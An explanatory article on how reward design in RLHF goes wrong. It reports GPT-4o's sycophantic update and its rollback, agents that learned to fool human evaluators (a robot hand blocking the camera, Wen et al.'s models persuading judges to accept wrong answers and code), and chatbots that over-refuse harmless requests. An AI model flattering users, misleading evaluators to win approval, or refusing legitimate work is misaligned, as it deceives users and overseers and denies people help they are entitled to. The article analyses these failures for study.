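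The user trial was a weaker check than it looked because OpenAI's measures for such trials include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. If users rate flattery highly, a flattering model will do well in both training and the trial. The navigation researchers who trained robots on distance and then judged them by distance had the same problem, but it is harder to spot in OpenAI's trial because real people supplied the ratings.

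By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI also said it would change its release process by adding sycophancy tests, treating problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, and giving more weight to hands-on testing even when user trials look good. It planned an optional early testing phase for some releases. In a shorter post a few days earlier, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it was revising how it used feedback to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

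### What OpenAI's account shows about the cause

In the shorter post, OpenAI attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. In the later post, it explains more cautiously that the update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and that the changes, each of which had looked beneficial by itself, may together have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI believes the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift.

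For example, harmless changes can combine this way when someone shows the chatbot a bad business plan. Honest criticism scores 1.0 on the main reward and flattery scores 0.4, but users give honest criticism a thumbs-up 70% of the time and flattery 90%.

| Reward | Honest criticism | Flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward only | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Main reward + 2 × approval rate | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| Half the main reward | 0.5 | 0.2 |
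| Half the main reward + 2 × approval rate | 1.9 | 2.0 |

Honesty still receives more reward than flattery if a developer either adds user approval to the reward or halves the main reward. If the developer makes both changes, flattery receives more. Testing each change separately would not have revealed this problem.

These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published none that would allow the same calculation for GPT-4o. It did not say how much weight the thumbs signal had or how much sycophancy increased. It also reported no experiment in which it removed only that signal from training. OpenAI's account shows that the update was noticeably more sycophantic and that the company's checks failed to stop it. The claim that user feedback caused the change is plausible, but it rests on the company's early assessment.

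Other research makes the explanation more plausible. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises a study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who analysed comparisons Anthropic had collected from its workers. The workers were more likely to prefer replies that matched the user's beliefs. Optimising a chatbot to score well with preference models also sometimes made it agree with users rather than tell the truth. The bias is therefore not limited to users who want praise for their own ideas.

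How that bias grows during training is less clear. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that earlier studies often could not separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the optimisation algorithm. Developers could fix a biased reward by collecting better comparisons, but this might not help much if the algorithm exaggerates small differences.

### Approval without correctness

The best-known example of an agent that earned approval without doing its task is a simulated robot hand. In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents from people's choices between short video clips. One agent was supposed to grasp a ball but learned to place its hand between the ball and the camera, so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The people comparing the clips had only one camera angle and could not judge depth well. The researchers fixed this by adding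 visual depth cues.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for the same failure in language models. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long text and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program. For the reading task they tried two rewards, one that imitated people's judgements of such arguments and one learned from general comparisons of chatbots. They then paid 35 people to judge answers within three minutes and ten computing students to judge programs within ten minutes, with bonuses for correct judgements.

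| Task and reward | Change in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general comparisons | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The judges didn't become careless, since they used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after the model's training and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

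The programming reward shows how this can happen. In a pilot study, people typically checked a program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests in the benchmark. This reward predicted human ratings better than actual correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. After training, wrong programs often passed all of the three to five tests that the judges wrote, although the model had never seen those tests. The programs were also harder to read, so judges had to rely more on the tests.

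When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models became more accurate and misled people much less often. This suggests that the main problem was the rewards, not reinforcement learning itself.

### A challenge to the experiment

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the reading task had been nearly impossible. The texts averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the model received fewer than 500 tokens of each. GPT-4o, which they used as a check, classified 86% to 88% of the shortened texts as lacking enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the text, so it could reward an argument only for sounding right.

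They repeated the training for one of the three cases, the reading task with general comparisons, but supplied the full text, used a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed at about 50% in the original experiment.

Chandna and colleagues attribute the original result in this setting entirely to the missing text, but one of their tests doesn't fully support this. When they cut the text again and kept their other changes, the model learned little, but its accuracy no longer fell as its reward rose. Something other than restoring the text, perhaps the newer model or the step-by-step reasoning, must have stopped the fall in accuracy. They also did not repeat the study with human judges, so they can't say whether people would still accept more wrong answers from the corrected model.

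The programming task had a milder version of the same fault. About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, and a low limit on program length may have led the model to write denser code. Chandna and colleagues did not retrain a model on this task.

The original finding still holds for the models that Wen and colleagues trained, since human judges did accept more of their wrong answers. The critique undermines the claim that ordinary training would have the same effect. A developer who gives the reward model enough information may get a more accurate chatbot. But some questions, such as whether personal advice will turn out well, can't be answered at the time of rating, and for these the conditions of the flawed experiment may be realistic. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and note that training on users' feedback has already led deployed products to mislead people.

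### Refusing harmless requests

A chatbot can also learn to avoid anything that resembles harm. Someone who asks how to kill a frozen computer program, or which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, usually has an innocent reason. A refusal then protects nobody, but a reward for harmlessness may still favour it.

Early in their project, Bai and colleagues found that many of their chatbots gave the same exaggerated reply to any remotely sensitive message, and recommended therapy to users who expressed the slightest displeasure. These chatbots' harmlessness scores were near the top of the range found in the human comparisons, while their helpfulness scores were ordinary. The researchers concluded that training had emphasized harmlessness too much, probably because refusing is much easier to learn than helping.

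The way Bai and colleagues collected the comparisons made this worse. Workers always picked the more harmful reply, so each conversation continued from that reply and got worse. The data contained many examples of what to avoid after a dangerous request, but hardly any of a good response, such as explaining why the request is harmful and trying to change the person's mind. Bai and colleagues partly fixed the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests for help. They recommend that others ask workers to pick the best reply rather than the more harmful one.

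Separate cost models can make the same mistake. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives two examples of replies labelled safe that the cost model from Safe RLHF scored as unsafe, at 0.80 and 0.70. A cost model trained directly on safety labels scored them 0.05 and 0.35, classifying both as safe. The paper attributes the error to training on comparisons, which force a model to call one of two replies more harmful even when both are benign. That can't be the whole explanation, because Dai and colleagues had added safety labels to their training to address this problem. The two chosen examples also don't show how often the error occurs.

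Most of the replies that a fairly accurate cost model flags as harmful can still be harmless, because harmless replies are so common. In the last round of Safe RLHF, the cost model classified about 86% of test replies correctly. If 950 of 1,000 replies were harmless and the model misclassified 14% of each kind, it would flag 133 harmless replies and 43 harmful ones, so about three-quarters of the replies it penalised would be harmless.

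A test that counts only harmful replies can't reveal whether a chatbot refuses too often, because a chatbot that refuses everything gets a perfect score. A developer also needs to test the chatbot on harmless requests that look dangerous and count how many it refuses.
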